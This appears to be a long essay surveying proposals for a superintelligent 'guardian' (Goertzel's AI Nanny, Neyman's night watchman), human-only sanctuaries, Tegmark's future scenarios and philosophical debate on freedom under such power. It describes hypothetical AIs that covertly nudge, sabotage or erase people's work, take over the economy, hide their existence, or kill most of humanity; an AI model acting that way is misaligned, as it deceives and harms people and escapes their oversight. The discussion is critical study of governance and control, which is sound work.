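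*U* = min<sub>*i*</sub> min(*b<sub>i</sub>*, *r<sub>i</sub>*).

Once every score is zero, such a guardian would have no reason to improve people's lives further, or to stop them from improving their own. But even with this small job, it can be very intrusive, because only the worst score matters. Suppose that searching a laboratory counts as a violation of −1 and a murder as −100. The guardian would then search every laboratory on Earth to prevent one murder.

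*«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* quotes the researcher Andrew Critch, who uses "boundary" to mean an approximate causal separation between regions, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. A virus released by a terrorist crosses people's boundaries, so the guardian would act against it. Cancer starts inside the body, so a guardian that respected boundaries would probably have to leave it alone. Goertzel's nanny, by contrast, has a duty to help abolish disease.

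A reader of the compilation objected that surgeons cut people open for good reasons. The reply was that a patient who consents has suffered no violation. The same reader raised a harder case, in which AIs take over the whole economy, wait until humans have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. Everybody dies, although no AI has touched anyone. The compilation's author answered that this would be theft if the AIs had promised to support people. That seems right, but it means the guardian must enforce promises as well as prevent attacks.

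Drexler's version was probably closer to a group of guardians than a single one. A commenter on Neyman's post compared it to the "Security Services" in Drexler's earlier report on comprehensive AI services, in which many specialised AIs do limited jobs and none has general control. Neyman also mentions a version of his own plan with separate systems for biological threats, unsafe AI and diplomacy.

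According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, Dalrymple now believes that the worldwide coordination his plan depended on will not happen. He still supports the engineering, in which operators would keep an unsafe AI contained and release only products, such as software, that came with a proof of their safety.

### A medical AI under each guardian

Suppose Brazil wants to train a powerful new AI to find cures for cancer. The AI would have to understand human biology far better than any AI that people already have, and the health ministry cannot say in advance what else it would learn. The two guardians would treat the project differently depending on how strong the AI was likely to become.

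| Brazil's planned AI | Goertzel's nanny | Neyman's night watchman |
|---|---|---|
| Designs drugs and can do little else | Permits it, and may help | Permits it |
| Generally clever, but far weaker than the guardian | Permits it unless it would hinder the nanny's work | Permits it, perhaps after an inspection |
| Strong enough to cause the guardian trouble | Forbids it until the handover | Inspects it, and permits it if it passes the audit |
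| Too strong for the guardian to audit reliably | Forbids it until the handover | Delays it until the guardian has improved |

Under the nanny, Brazil could not apply for permission, because Goertzel describes no procedure for licensing or inspection. The nanny would detect the project through its surveillance, perhaps when Brazil ordered the computer chips, and assess whether the finished AI could threaten the nanny's other goals. Its mandate to abolish disease would count in the project's favour, since blocking a cure would itself be a failure at one of those goals. But the nanny could use its greater intelligence to do the research itself and give Brazil the drugs. Brazilian scientists would then lose much of their reason to work, though patients would lose nothing.

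If the nanny decided that the AI would be too strong, it would stop the project before it was finished, because its mandate covers development as well as use. Brazil would then have to wait for the handover, which could be nearly two centuries away. Even then Brazil would not get to decide, because the nanny has to hand over control to a more intelligent AI, which might have its own views about the project.

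The night watchman would probably notice the project in the same way, then estimate how capable the AI could become. If the estimate was well below the watchman's ceiling, it would leave Brazil alone, because its job is neither to cure cancer nor to prevent a cure. If the AI might come close to the ceiling, inspectors would follow the training and check whether the AI would help with an invasion, design a plague for someone who asked, or secretly build a stronger version of itself. Brazil could use the AI in its hospitals if it passed, or change the design and try again if it failed.

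Even after approval, the night watchman would have to monitor how people used an AI that designs drugs, because it could also design a virus. If Brazil thought the verdict was wrong, it could take the dispute to Neyman's court. But changing the underlying rule would require the agreement of the major powers, and Brazil might not count as one of them.

To pass the audit, Brazil's AI must never do anything that the night watchman would try to prevent. In any serious conflict between Brazil and the night watchman, Brazil's own AI would therefore refuse to take Brazil's side. Brazil could have almost any medical technology it liked, but not an AI that it could use against the night watchman.

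Dalrymple's containment vessel suggests a compromise for the last row of the table. Brazil could run the AI in isolation and let out only the design for a drug. This might suit medicine well, because a hospital needs the drug but not the AI that invented it. It would still be slower than letting the AI work freely, because nobody can prove from a design alone that a drug is safe in the human body, so doctors would have to run trials.

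### Objections to the night watchman

States negotiate today knowing that war is the last resort. A commenter on Neyman's post pointed out that if the night watchman rules out war, the outcome of negotiations depends on what replaces it as the last resort, because a party's bargaining power comes from what it gets if the talks fail. On Earth, everyone might keep what they own now. Nobody yet owns anything in the rest of the galaxy, so the treaty would need a new rule for it, and some major power might find that rule worse than taking its chances without a guardian. The commenter thought a compromise might still be possible if the benefits were large enough, but it could force people to settle at the start the questions Neyman hoped to leave for later.

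The same problem applies to amending the guardian's duties. If a change needs consensus, the existing rules stay in force whenever talks fail. A country that benefits from how the night watchman sets its ceiling can therefore block a change by refusing to agree.

Disputed territory is harder still, because the night watchman cannot prevent invasions without deciding where the borders are. Neyman accepts that China might refuse to sign the treaty unless it made an exception for Taiwan. He thinks this exception would be sad but perhaps necessary. A commenter asked what the night watchman should do if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people, or if an ethnic group tried to secede from a state that was murdering its members. Neyman lists genocide among the things to prevent, which partly answers the second case. For the rest, he relies on compromises written in advance and on the court. His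 precedent is the American Constitution, whose framers compromised even over the slave trade. That precedent is not entirely reassuring, because the bargain over slavery eventually broke down in a civil war, which the night watchman would not allow.

Governments also might not sign. Another commenter doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Neyman answers that many possible deals would be better for everyone than an uncontrolled race to superintelligence. This is plausible when the rivals are about equally strong and afraid of each other, but a country that expected to win the race would have much less reason to agree. Neyman suggests that if the two sides cannot trust a single guardian, China could build one to oversee the United States and its allies, while an American one oversees everybody else. That arrangement would still need a way to settle disagreements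 between the two guardians, for example over Taiwan.

Propaganda could do great damage without any violence. One commenter imagined the United States or China ordering a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture. If the night watchman did nothing, a country might lose its self-determination. To forbid such campaigns, it would need a rule for telling illegitimate influence from ordinary persuasion, and a slightly mistaken rule could shape public debate for centuries. Neyman is willing to police some kinds of pressure, since he would ban underhanded negotiation, but his ban does not help much here because propaganda need not be part of a negotiation.

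The same commenter raised the possibility of gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence as AIs take over more of the work and the decisions. Brazil's medical AI could contribute to this without breaking any rules. After twenty years of excellent prescriptions, few doctors might understand why any of them work, and the ministry might approve whatever the AI recommended. The commenter suggested that an enforced peace could make the problem easier to solve, because states would feel less pressure to compete economically. That would help a country that already wanted to slow down and train its doctors properly, but it would not make other countries want to, and the night watchman has no duty to require it.

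Several commenters objected to the monopoly of force. One called it "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism" and an existential risk in its own right. The guardian would have to restrict access to space, monitor AI training, watch everyone closely enough to prevent a surprise attack, and hold enough power to defeat any rebellion. If its makers had made a mistake, or somebody had corrupted it, nobody could remove it by force. Neyman's protections are the procedures for amendment and retirement, and an optional separation of powers in which one AI proposes an action, a second checks that the action is within the guardian's remit, and a third carries it out. These protections would help against an error in one part of the system, but less against an error that all three AIs had learned from the same training.

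The commenter preferred a future that relied on freedom and faster progress in defensive technology, but was open to persuasion about having several night watchmen. These guardians might work best if their territories were completely separate and people could move freely between them. Some might be laxer than others about AI, which the commenter saw as an advantage because it would guard against worldwide tyranny. But it would also weaken the limit on what people may build, because if an AI built under the laxest guardian could defeat the others, that guardian would in effect set the limit for the whole world.

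Finally, Neyman assumes that people will know how to align a superintelligence. Some commenters asked why anybody should then settle for a night watchman instead of building an AI that makes everyone flourish. The best answer is probably political, since the United States and China could agree that they do not want a nuclear war long before they agreed on what a flourishing society looks like. A guardian with a small job also leaves people more room to change their minds.

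### Would people always be behind?

How long human-controlled AI can keep advancing depends on whether the guardian also improves. Suppose the guardian starts with a capability of 100 and can safely tolerate other AIs up to half its level. The best human-controlled AI starts at 10 and doubles every five years. If the guardian never improves, human-controlled AI reaches the limit of 50 after about 12 years and then stops. Under Goertzel's timetable, it would stay there for another 188 years, although work on batteries and crops could continue.

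If the guardian doubles its capability every ten years, human-controlled AI reaches the ceiling after about 23 years, when the ceiling is at 250. After that, it can keep improving, but only at the guardian's pace, doubling every ten years instead of every five. If the guardian doubled every five years or faster, human-controlled AI would never reach the ceiling.

A rising ceiling therefore avoids a freeze, as long as the guardian keeps improving and keeps its original aims as it does. Goertzel worried that a guardian might lose its aims as it improved, so he limited his AI Nanny's self-improvement. The guardian may also stop improving eventually, since physics presumably limits how capable any AI can become, and it would then have to stop raising the ceiling. But by then people would have AIs far more capable than any that exist today, so a ban on going further would be a much smaller loss.

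People would still be behind the guardian. In the example, the guardian is always at least twice as capable as the best AI that people control, and the absolute gap grows from 90 points at the start to 250 after 23 years. Neyman intends this, and expects the night watchman to be "by far the most capable AI" and to keep that lead until the major powers amend or retire it.

*Plausibility of cyborgism for protecting boundaries?* suggests enhancing people until they are strong enough to defend themselves, and compares a guardian that protects them from outside to a parent who keeps a child indoors all day. But a person strong enough to resist every attacker could probably also resist the guardian, so the ceiling would have to apply to enhanced humans too. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis doubts that enhancement could let humans catch up with AI anyway. As Goertzel recounts, he argues that a grain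 of sand could in principle compute far more than the whole human race does now, so the human part of any human-machine hybrid would soon hardly matter.

The other option is to retire the guardian. This would remove the limit on what people may build, but it could restart the race that the guardian was there to prevent. Neyman mentions that countries might freely form a world government, which the night watchman would not prevent. Such a government would need a way to control rival superintelligences, and the obvious way is another superintelligence.

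Being behind the guardian would not be a great misfortune in itself. Most people already live among cleverer people, and Brazilians would be glad of a cure for cancer even if the guardian could have found it sooner. But people could not easily check the guardian's judgement. If it announced that the ceiling could not safely rise for the next thirty years, it might be right, it might be too cautious, or its aims might have drifted. Brazil's scientists would need an AI about as capable as the guardian to find out which, and the guardian would have to approve that AI first.

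## Would a territory reserved for humans have to stay as it is?

Goertzel's nanny and Neyman's night watchman would both have to watch laboratories all over the Earth, because people and powerful AIs would share the planet. If humans had a territory of their own and the superintelligences lived elsewhere, a night watchman might only need to guard the border. People inside could then invent what they liked, as long as their inventions stayed inside and nobody had ordered the watchman to keep the territory unchanged.

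### One star system in a septillion

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes such a territory because of a worry about bias. If people make AI safe, they will probably decide the future of the whole universe. They could fill it with biological humans like themselves, or with something stranger, such as digital minds in simulated worlds. The stranger future might be far better, because if a digital life is worth as much as a biological one and uses fewer resources, the same universe could hold thousands or millions of times as much value. But people are poor judges of a future that has no place for them, and the essay compares this to reasoning with a gun pointed at one's head.

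Its remedy is to promise everyone now alive a permanent home. People would reserve the Earth or the solar system for humans only, and then think more calmly about the rest of the universe.

The promise would give up very little. According to the essay, there could be a septillion star systems within reach (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), so at worst one in a septillion would be put to poor use. Suppose the promise raises the chance of a good decision about the rest by only one in a trillion, and a bad decision would waste all of them. On average, the promise would still save a trillion star systems while giving up one. The exact count hardly matters. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* uses an estimate of about 4 billion reachable galaxies. At 100 billion stars each, that is 2,500 times fewer than a septillion, but the average gain would still be about 400 million star systems.

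The same arithmetic could also lead whoever runs the rest of the universe to insist on strict limits on invention inside the sanctuary. A one-in-a-trillion chance that something the residents invent will escape and ruin everything outside is as bad, on average, as the loss of a trillion star systems. Reserving the territory therefore sacrifices little only if dangerous inventions can be kept inside it.

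The essay does not ask for a freeze, and a freeze would partly defeat the sanctuary's purpose, which is to stop people from deciding out of fear. Someone who expects to live forever in a replica of 2026 may still vote for whatever future avoids that. The sanctuary therefore has to be somewhere people would be content to live, and many of them would want new medicines and machines. The argument justifies a promise to people now alive because their fear would distort the decision. It gives less support for a promise to their descendants, who do not exist yet and have no part in that decision.

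### Human zones, hidden protectors and zoos

*Life 3.0* (Tegmark, 2017) describes a world where humans get their territory through property law. In this "libertarian utopia", superintelligences, humans and hybrids of the two live under one rule, the protection of private property. Early on, some groups of humans agreed to forbid the sale of land in their zones to non-humans. The zones also ban machines with human-level general intelligence and don't allow people who have enhanced themselves to live there. Life in these zones resembles life today, but with little poverty and with cures for most diseases. Technology still changes, partly because residents copy any of the outside machines' technology that they can understand and reproduce.

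Tegmark doubts that a territory reserved for humans would last. The machines need nothing from the humans and may see no reason to respect their property. Even if they do respect it, they could persuade the residents to campaign for land sales, and a parent might gladly sell a field to save a sick child. Births might also fall until the territory was empty, perhaps within a few thousand years. A night watchman could stop the machines from seizing the land, but it couldn't stop births from falling.

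In another of his worlds, a superintelligence rules as a benevolent dictator and divides the Earth into sectors that people can choose between. One sector is for art, another is for wildlife, and in the traditional sector people grow their own food without fear of famine. Each sector has its own rules, but the AI forbids people in all of them to harm each other, make weapons or try to create a rival superintelligence. Nearly all other invention is legal but has little point, because the AI has already made the discoveries and shares them with anyone who asks. Some residents rediscover things for fun.

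In Tegmark's protector god scenario, a superintelligence hides so well that many people doubt it exists. It might give an inventor a useful idea in her sleep, but people can use only the technology that they reinvent and understand themselves. Tegmark adds that the AI may hold them back so that its own technology stays far enough ahead to escape notice. Because nobody would know about this limit, an engineer whose experiments kept failing would blame her equipment, and she could never argue that the limit was too low.

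In Tegmark's zookeeper scenario, an all-powerful AI keeps some humans around, much as people keep pandas. Tegmark does not discuss invention there, but he notes that people design zoos to please visitors rather than pandas. Presumably the AI would allow inventions that made the humans more interesting to watch. He also describes another route to the zoo, which is more worrying for anyone drafting a guardian's instructions. The makers of a friendly AI tell it to keep at least a billion humans safe and happy, and it confines them to a happiness factory with virtual reality and recreational drugs. The instructions did not mention letting people make decisions or invent things, so the AI had no reason to preserve either ability.

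Tegmark's Reversion scenario comes closest to a complete freeze. A superintelligence kills most of humanity with an engineered pandemic, including everyone who knows anything about science or technology. It teaches the survivors to farm with early medieval tools, while its robots remove every trace of modern technology and stop all attempts to record or rebuild it. Then it destroys itself, and the freeze continues without enforcement because nobody remembers modern technology. Tegmark thinks this would give humanity a little over a thousand years, but that people would eventually either become high-tech again or die out.

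### A small share of matter

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* expects AIs, not humans, to divide up the universe. Humans would probably survive and live well, but never get more than a tiny share of the resources. This requires only that the AIs care about people a little. The essay compares this to a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which humans would probably not want to die out if they could preserve it safely while giving up almost nothing.

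People could live well on so little because technology would no longer be scarce. Once a superintelligence knows how to build an excellent hospital, it can reuse that knowledge any number of times. But it cannot create more matter, so it has to choose who gets the existing matter. Humans would get a small share, along with the best technology that share could support.

A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so a person who kept enhancing herself using the territory's small share of matter would stop well short of the strongest superintelligences, however good her technology was. That share would also run out sooner than a larger one, though only long after the stars have burned out.

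This limit works without anyone forbidding anything. Humanity now uses roughly 20 terawatts of power, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, a sanctuary limited to the Earth would be using the equivalent of all that sunlight after about 460 years. If it could use the Sun's whole output, growth could continue until about 1,500 years from now. Energy use would then have to level off, but people could go on inventing things that a freeze would have blocked from the first year, such as a better vaccine, which need not take more energy than the old one.

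But a limit on matter does little for safety inside the territory. Residents who could not overpower the AIs outside could still kill each other with a lethal virus, which weighs almost nothing. Even a modest territory might also have enough energy to run many minds smarter than any human, since a human brain runs on 12 watts by Tegmark's figure.

A reply in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that humans might have a share of the computing everywhere instead of a separate region. People who lived as software in this way would have no border to guard, and they would have to decide whether a rule such as "humans only" still applied to them.

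### Why spare even a little?

A commenter on the essay objected with an analogy from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the AIs surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), they could leave a gap just large enough to light the Earth and lose only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. The same fraction of a 10-billion-dollar fortune is about $4.50. Billionaires do not send everyone $4.50, and the commenter argued that losing so little sunlight is likewise no reason for the AIs to spare humanity. The commenter added that the AIs' construction work would probably get in humanity's way at some point, and the AIs would then have to decide to build around humanity.

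The commenter replied that rich people do give money away, and that humanity as a whole is a much more conspicuous cause than one stranger who would like $4.50. The commenter had already mentioned that Jeff Bezos paid to raise rocket engines from the Apollo 11 mission off the ocean floor and gave them to the Smithsonian. But that example also shows that the giver decides what to give. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might find that it needed the fewest resources if it scanned everyone's brain, covered the Earth in factories at once, and rebuilt the people later when there was more room. The discussion even considers an AI that devotes fewer resources still, and preserves humanity only in the sense of restarting it from genetic records and internet archives after letting everyone now alive die.

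Another commenter thought the outcome was fragile, because humans would go extinct if the AIs valued them slightly less and would get some real power if the AIs valued them slightly more. That may be too pessimistic, since reserving a territory would take so few resources that a wide range of weak concern would be enough. But the commenter is right that the AIs need some concern for humans to begin with. In *Sanctuary for Humans*, humans decide, so they have an obvious motive to save a place for themselves. If AIs decide, somebody must have given them a motive beforehand, and it must be fairly specific if humans are to keep the actual Earth.

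### The anthill that nobody may alter

Even if the powerful want to preserve a territory for someone weaker, they need to know what counts as preserving it. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* by putting humans in the place of the superintelligence. He writes seven short fictional memoirs by humans whose purpose is to do what ants would want, in the ants' own terms. The humans receive their instructions in a different way in each memoir.

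In the first case, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They do only such tasks and never study the world, so when ants start dying in large numbers, the humans don't know what to do. In the fifth, they know that a fungus is killing the ants but may take only actions that the ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from the others but may not develop an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

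The humans in the sixth memoir may do almost anything. They have covered Mars with laboratories, are learning to deal with meteorites and volcanic eruptions, and hope to steer the Earth to safety as the Sun changes. But they may not change the structure of the hills or move the ants into space, because the Ant Hill is "a sacred concept and not open to modification". The ants are about as safe as anyone could make them, but will live in the same kind of hill forever. Conitzer wonders whether they might have liked to spread to other planets, even if this meant slightly different hills, which nobody can offer them under this arrangement.

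A human sanctuary would need a similar instruction, and its founders could easily write a bad one. If they told the guardian to preserve the Earth as humans know it, the Earth would have to stay as it was in the year of the founding. Ants hardly ever redesign their hills, so it matters little whether such a rule binds only their protectors or the ants too. It matters much more for humans, who do rebuild their surroundings. Londoners could still rebuild their city every fifty years under a rule that stopped only the guardian from rebuilding it, but a rule that also bound Londoners would freeze the city permanently. The founders should therefore protect the residents' right to change the place rather than its current form.

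A rule that binds only the guardian also has a drawback. If the guardian is forbidden to change anything inside the territory, it may have to let a plague kill the residents. The founders could let it help when the residents ask, but the residents might not recognise the plague in time to ask. Conitzer's sixth memoir handles this problem better than the fifth, because the humans guard against new diseases without waiting for the ants to understand them.

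Even a well-written instruction has to define some of its words, and "human" is the hardest to define. Conitzer avoids this difficulty with what he calls a "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption, under which people's brains stay roughly as they are. This assumption is reasonable in a thought experiment, but the founders of a sanctuary would have to make it law or do without it. Conitzer also doubts that anyone could neatly separate what may change from what must stay the same.

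His seventh memoir has no sacred concepts. Instead, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so they could watch other colonies develop at an accelerated pace. A guardian with this much discretion would not be bound by the founders' definitions. But it could approve or refuse almost any change on the residents' behalf, and they might be as unable to follow its reasoning as the ants are to follow the council's.

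### Ana, Ben and Carla

Suppose the whole Earth is a sanctuary, the superintelligences live beyond the Moon, and a night watchman guards the border. Ana wants an implant that would double her memory, Ben wants to leave, and Carla is building an AI in her garage that may turn out smarter than any human. What happens to them depends on the rule the sanctuary's founders chose.

| Rule | Ana's implant | Ben's departure | Carla's AI | Other inventions |
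|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the territory as the founders left it | Forbidden | Forbidden, if the founders also fixed who lives there | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Humans only, with a right to leave | Only if she moves out | Permitted | Forbidden at human level or above | Permitted, unless too dangerous |
| Guard the border and nothing else | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted until it tries to get out | Permitted |

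A humans-only rule is a selective restriction, unlike a permanent freeze that keeps the territory as the founders left it. How much residents give up under the rule depends largely on where the founders draw the line. Tegmark points out that many people already have pacemakers, hearing aids or artificial limbs. Ana could argue that her implant is only a better version of her grandmother's hearing aid. A drug that treats dementia might also sharpen a healthy memory, and a ban on using it for enhancement would be hard to enforce without restricting its use as a treatment.

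Better medicine would make Ana's case stronger. A commenter on *Sanctuary for Humans* imagined people who want to fit a thousand years of memories into their minds, and thought physical brains would eventually have trouble doing this. If the sanctuary cured ageing but still banned memory implants, Ana would one day have to choose between leaving and forgetting her childhood.

The residents of a territory reserved for humans might vote to change its definition of a human. If the founders made this impossible, their definition would be permanent, even though everything else could change. If they allowed it, the territory might one day contain nobody they would have called human. That seems acceptable if the residents choose each change freely and anyone who dislikes it can keep a district with the old rules. The territory was meant to stop others from replacing people against their will, and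 a resident who chooses to replace her own memory is changing only herself.

Ben's case is simpler in principle, since letting him leave does not require anyone to stop inventing. The people who stay can keep their own rules, much as the Amish do inside a larger state. But his right to leave could help him very little in practice. In Tegmark's sectors, the AI teaches every child that other sectors exist and that they are free to move there, and everyone has access to fast transport. Someone who breaks a local rule can usually choose banishment instead of the punishment. Even so, two women who fall in love in a sector that jails people for homosexuality must go to prison or leave for good and never again see the friends who stay behind.

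Ben would also need something to live on outside, and he could hardly earn a living among superintelligences that do every job better. In the libertarian utopia, most humans outside the human-only zones live on an income that machines gave them in exchange for some of their land. Ben's territory forbids such sales, so the rule that protects it would make it harder for him to leave. The founders could solve this by setting aside a share of resources for each emigrant.

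They would also have to decide whether emigrants may come back. If Ana gets her implant outside and can never return, many residents will stay rather than risk losing their families. If she can visit, she will bring news of life outside, which residents need to decide sensibly whether to leave. But a superintelligence that wanted the land could use her visits to influence them, perhaps without her knowing. A border that blocked all such influence would also keep out the facts. Total ignorance seems worse than exposure to this influence, because a person who has never heard of the outside has no real choice about leaving.

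A right to leave would do little to protect Carla's neighbours, because her AI might take over the sanctuary before they could get out. Tegmark's Gatekeeper is one model of a guardian that could stop her with as little disruption as possible. It would begin by spreading ideas about the virtues of human self-determination and the danger of superintelligence. If she carried on, it would discourage her, then distract her, then sabotage her work, and it might finally erase her progress from her computers and her memory. Carla might never notice any of this. An inspector who came to her garage would disrupt her life more, but she would know which rule she had broken and could campaign to change it.

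How closely the night watchman has to look inside the territory depends on whom it is protecting. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that AIs with a large enough advantage would need few resources to guard against any danger humans might pose. If the night watchman protects only those AIs, it can perhaps leave Carla alone until her machine tries to cross the border. An AI with one planet's resources would be far weaker than rivals with thousands of stars, but those rivals have so much to lose that even a tiny chance of its escaping might worry them.

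If the night watchman is also there to protect the people on Earth, guarding the border is not enough, because Carla's AI could kill them all without leaving. Although a separate territory keeps residents from being outbid and outgrown by their neighbours, the watchman would still have to monitor their computers, much as it would on an Earth that humans shared with superintelligences. The ban could still be fairly narrow. Carla could build translation software or a self-driving tractor, as long as she stopped short of human-level general intelligence.

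Her neighbours might also vote to let her finish. Those who voted against it would then need time to leave before she switched it on.

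## Can people govern themselves under a power they cannot overrule?

Suppose the residents of the sanctuary vote to allow Ana's memory implant, and the night watchman lets the vote stand. Nobody has stopped them from doing anything, but the night watchman could have overturned the vote, and they could not have prevented it. Whether they governed themselves or only got permission depends on what freedom requires.

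On the simplest account, people are free as long as nobody interferes with their choices. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks they must also have no master who could interfere at will, a condition he calls non-domination. People who met both conditions might still feel they had no control over their lives if their choices made no difference, so freedom may also require choices that matter. A benevolent guardian could provide one of these kinds of freedom without the others.

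| Arrangement | Does anyone interfere? | Is there a master? | Do people's choices matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guardian that could stop anything and never has | No | Yes | Yes |
| A guardian that bans only rival AIs | Yes, with a few people | Yes | Mostly |
| A guardian that bans nothing but solves every problem first | No | Yes | Less and less |
| A freeze that voters chose and can repeal, with no guardian | Yes, with anyone who wants to invent | No, if people can challenge it | Yes, though inventors lose a good deal |

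### A master who never interferes

On Pettit's definition, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the definition, in which the dominating party can interfere "with impunity and at will". Having this power is enough for domination, even if nobody ever uses it. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, repeats Pettit's example of a horse whose rider lets it go wherever it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

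A guardian that watched over the Earth for a century without once stepping in would still be everyone's master. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, concludes that even a kind superintelligence would enslave people. He compares them to pets with "the run of the house", which can play only as long as their owner allows it. He also borrows Pettit's eyeball test, which asks whether people can look each other in the eye without bowing and scraping. Sparrow expects that people living under a superintelligence would work hard to please it.

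Pettit thinks a government can interfere with people without being their master. Citizens of a working democracy can challenge a tax they dislike and, as a last resort, overthrow the government that imposed it. Sparrow thinks it would not be enough for a guardian to consult people and explain its decisions, because they could not stop it if its reasons failed to convince them. A guarantee that it would never want to harm people would not satisfy him either. He thinks it would have to be unable to harm them, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence.

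Neyman's night watchman comes closer to passing Pettit's test than Goertzel's nanny does, because the major powers could amend its duties or retire it. If it reliably obeyed them, it would be a little like a central bank, which sets interest rates without asking parliament but works under a mandate that parliament can change. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that legislators understand enough of what a central bank is doing to contest its decisions. If a guardian is far more capable than everyone who supervises it, its supervisors will lack that understanding. The domination comes from this gap in capability, which redesigning the institution will not close.

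Under Pettit's test, two guardians with the same power dominate people equally, even if one has banned all invention and the other has banned nothing, because either could change its policy tomorrow. The test therefore counts against having such a guardian at all, and is little help in deciding what one should allow. A permanent freeze makes people's position somewhat worse, since they will never be able to challenge the guardian if they cannot improve their tools. But a limit on technology that rises over time also keeps them behind the guardian. Sparrow would rather halt research that might lead to superintelligence, a selective restriction that people could impose on themselves before such a guardian existed.

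People would also lose some freedom without a guardian, because a warlord with an engineered plague would dominate them too. Pettit worries about private domination as well as domination by the state, and a guardian that disarmed the warlord would replace private domination with something like state domination. That might be an improvement, but Sparrow's argument provides no way to compare the two.

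Luck tests the argument by applying it to God. An all-powerful God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power. So if people should not want anything to dominate them, they should hope that God does not exist. Many people hope the opposite, including some who do not believe in God. They have to reject one of Sparrow's premises, perhaps by deciding that some domination is worth accepting. In Luck's philosophical version, however, God is good by definition, while a guardian is good only if its engineers made no serious mistake. Someone could therefore accept living under God, who cannot be wicked, but refuse to live under a guardian that could become wicked even if it has been good so far.

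### Decisions that belong to the person

People under a power they cannot overrule might still make decisions that are truly their own. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* defends this possibility by comparing a superintelligence to the laws of physics, which leave people's agency intact. An obvious weakness of the comparison is that a superintelligence, unlike the laws of physics, might be able to talk a person into almost anything.

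The essay defines a person's legitimate decisions by the lives she could have led, rather than by what she ends up doing. A computer running a given program must follow its instructions, but a person can develop in different ways. The same woman might become a nun or a banker depending on whom she met at nineteen. The definition considers every life she could have led, except those in which something rewrote her brain or a superintelligence or a brilliant swindler controlled her. Her legitimate decisions are the ones she reaches in the remaining lives, taken together. That collection does not depend on which life she actually leads, so nobody can change it by manipulating her now.

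Suppose the night watchman is trying to determine whether Ana really wants her implant or a machine beyond the border put the idea into her head. It could work out what she would do in a thousand of these lives. If she chose the implant in 900 of them, the wish is probably hers. If she chose it in 500, the answer is less clear. The proposal is mostly to let Ana decide, within those lives, how to weigh them and even which of them count, in the hope that her answers would become stable. They might not, or they might end up different depending on where the process began.

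A superintelligence could not make these decisions for Ana, because with too much help they would no longer be hers. Similarly, it could tell Brazil whether a new drug was safe, but it would still need to learn from Brazilians whether they wanted to live to 200. It might learn this by calculation, without asking anybody. The author accepts that people might exist only in a superintelligence's imagination, at least until they decided there that they wanted some other form, but most people who want to govern themselves would also want to take part in person.

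Commenters on a related essay, *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do*, objected that an AI could get whatever decision it wanted by controlling what a person sees. One pointed out that whoever lights the stove makes a kettle boil without directing the individual water molecules. The author replied that a person under such strong manipulation is no longer present, so the decision is not hers. This reply keeps the definition of a person's own decision intact, but it doesn't protect her from being manipulated.

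Milder influence is harder to classify. Another commenter imagined a superintelligence that makes a driverless car bump into someone's car so that two well-suited people will meet, and counted this as help, like a friend seating them together at a dinner party. A guardian could restrict technology with similar nudges. If a gifted chemist was two years from a dangerous discovery, it might arrange for her to meet a violinist and take up music. It could bring about a complete freeze without banning anything, and nobody would know there was a policy to oppose. A guardian that respects self-determination therefore has to announce its restrictions, even when a quiet nudge would be gentler.

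### Losing practice

A commenter on *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* thought the more likely danger was that people would defer to AI instead of developing and keeping their own skills. Even controlling short-term urges may be a skill that needs practice. The imaginary lives do not solve this problem, because Ana may make excellent decisions in all thousand of them while the real Ana relies on the guardian for decisions as small as what to have for lunch.

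The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar fear about whole societies. He worries that within five, ten or twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Neyman's procedures for amending the guardian's duties would then be of little use, because people would not know what to ask for.

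A freeze would not restore the skills of self-government. People with the tools of 2026 could still ask the AI guardian to settle every lawsuit and plan every city, and they would have fewer new questions to practise on. Limiting the guardian's role would help more, and perhaps so would having it refuse to answer some questions.

### Living inside a fence

Sparrow's image of the pet with the run of the house also suggests that people whose freedom is granted by design are still confined. They may go wherever they like within limits that somebody else set. They might feel perfectly free only because they have never tried to do anything the designer disliked.

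Everyone is born into limits that others chose, such as a constitution or a street plan, so the objection cannot be only that someone else designed the limits. It matters more whether people know about the limits and can change them. Neyman's treaty would at least put the guardian's duties in writing. Under Tegmark's hidden protector god, people do not know that the limits exist. If its founders announced a permanent freeze openly, people would know about it but could not change it, and without new inventions they might never learn much about what it ruled out.

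### What would be left to do?

Choices may also stop mattering because a stronger mind could always do better. Yudkowsky's *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) illustrates this with fiction. In C. S. Lewis's Narnia, four children arrive as heroes, but the lion Aslan does most of the work. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, humans live in great comfort while superintelligent Minds handle nearly everything important. Yudkowsky thinks people with ordinary human emotions should not have to share a playing field with superintelligences, however kind. One could keep superintelligences off the field, or create people who do not mind being overshadowed.

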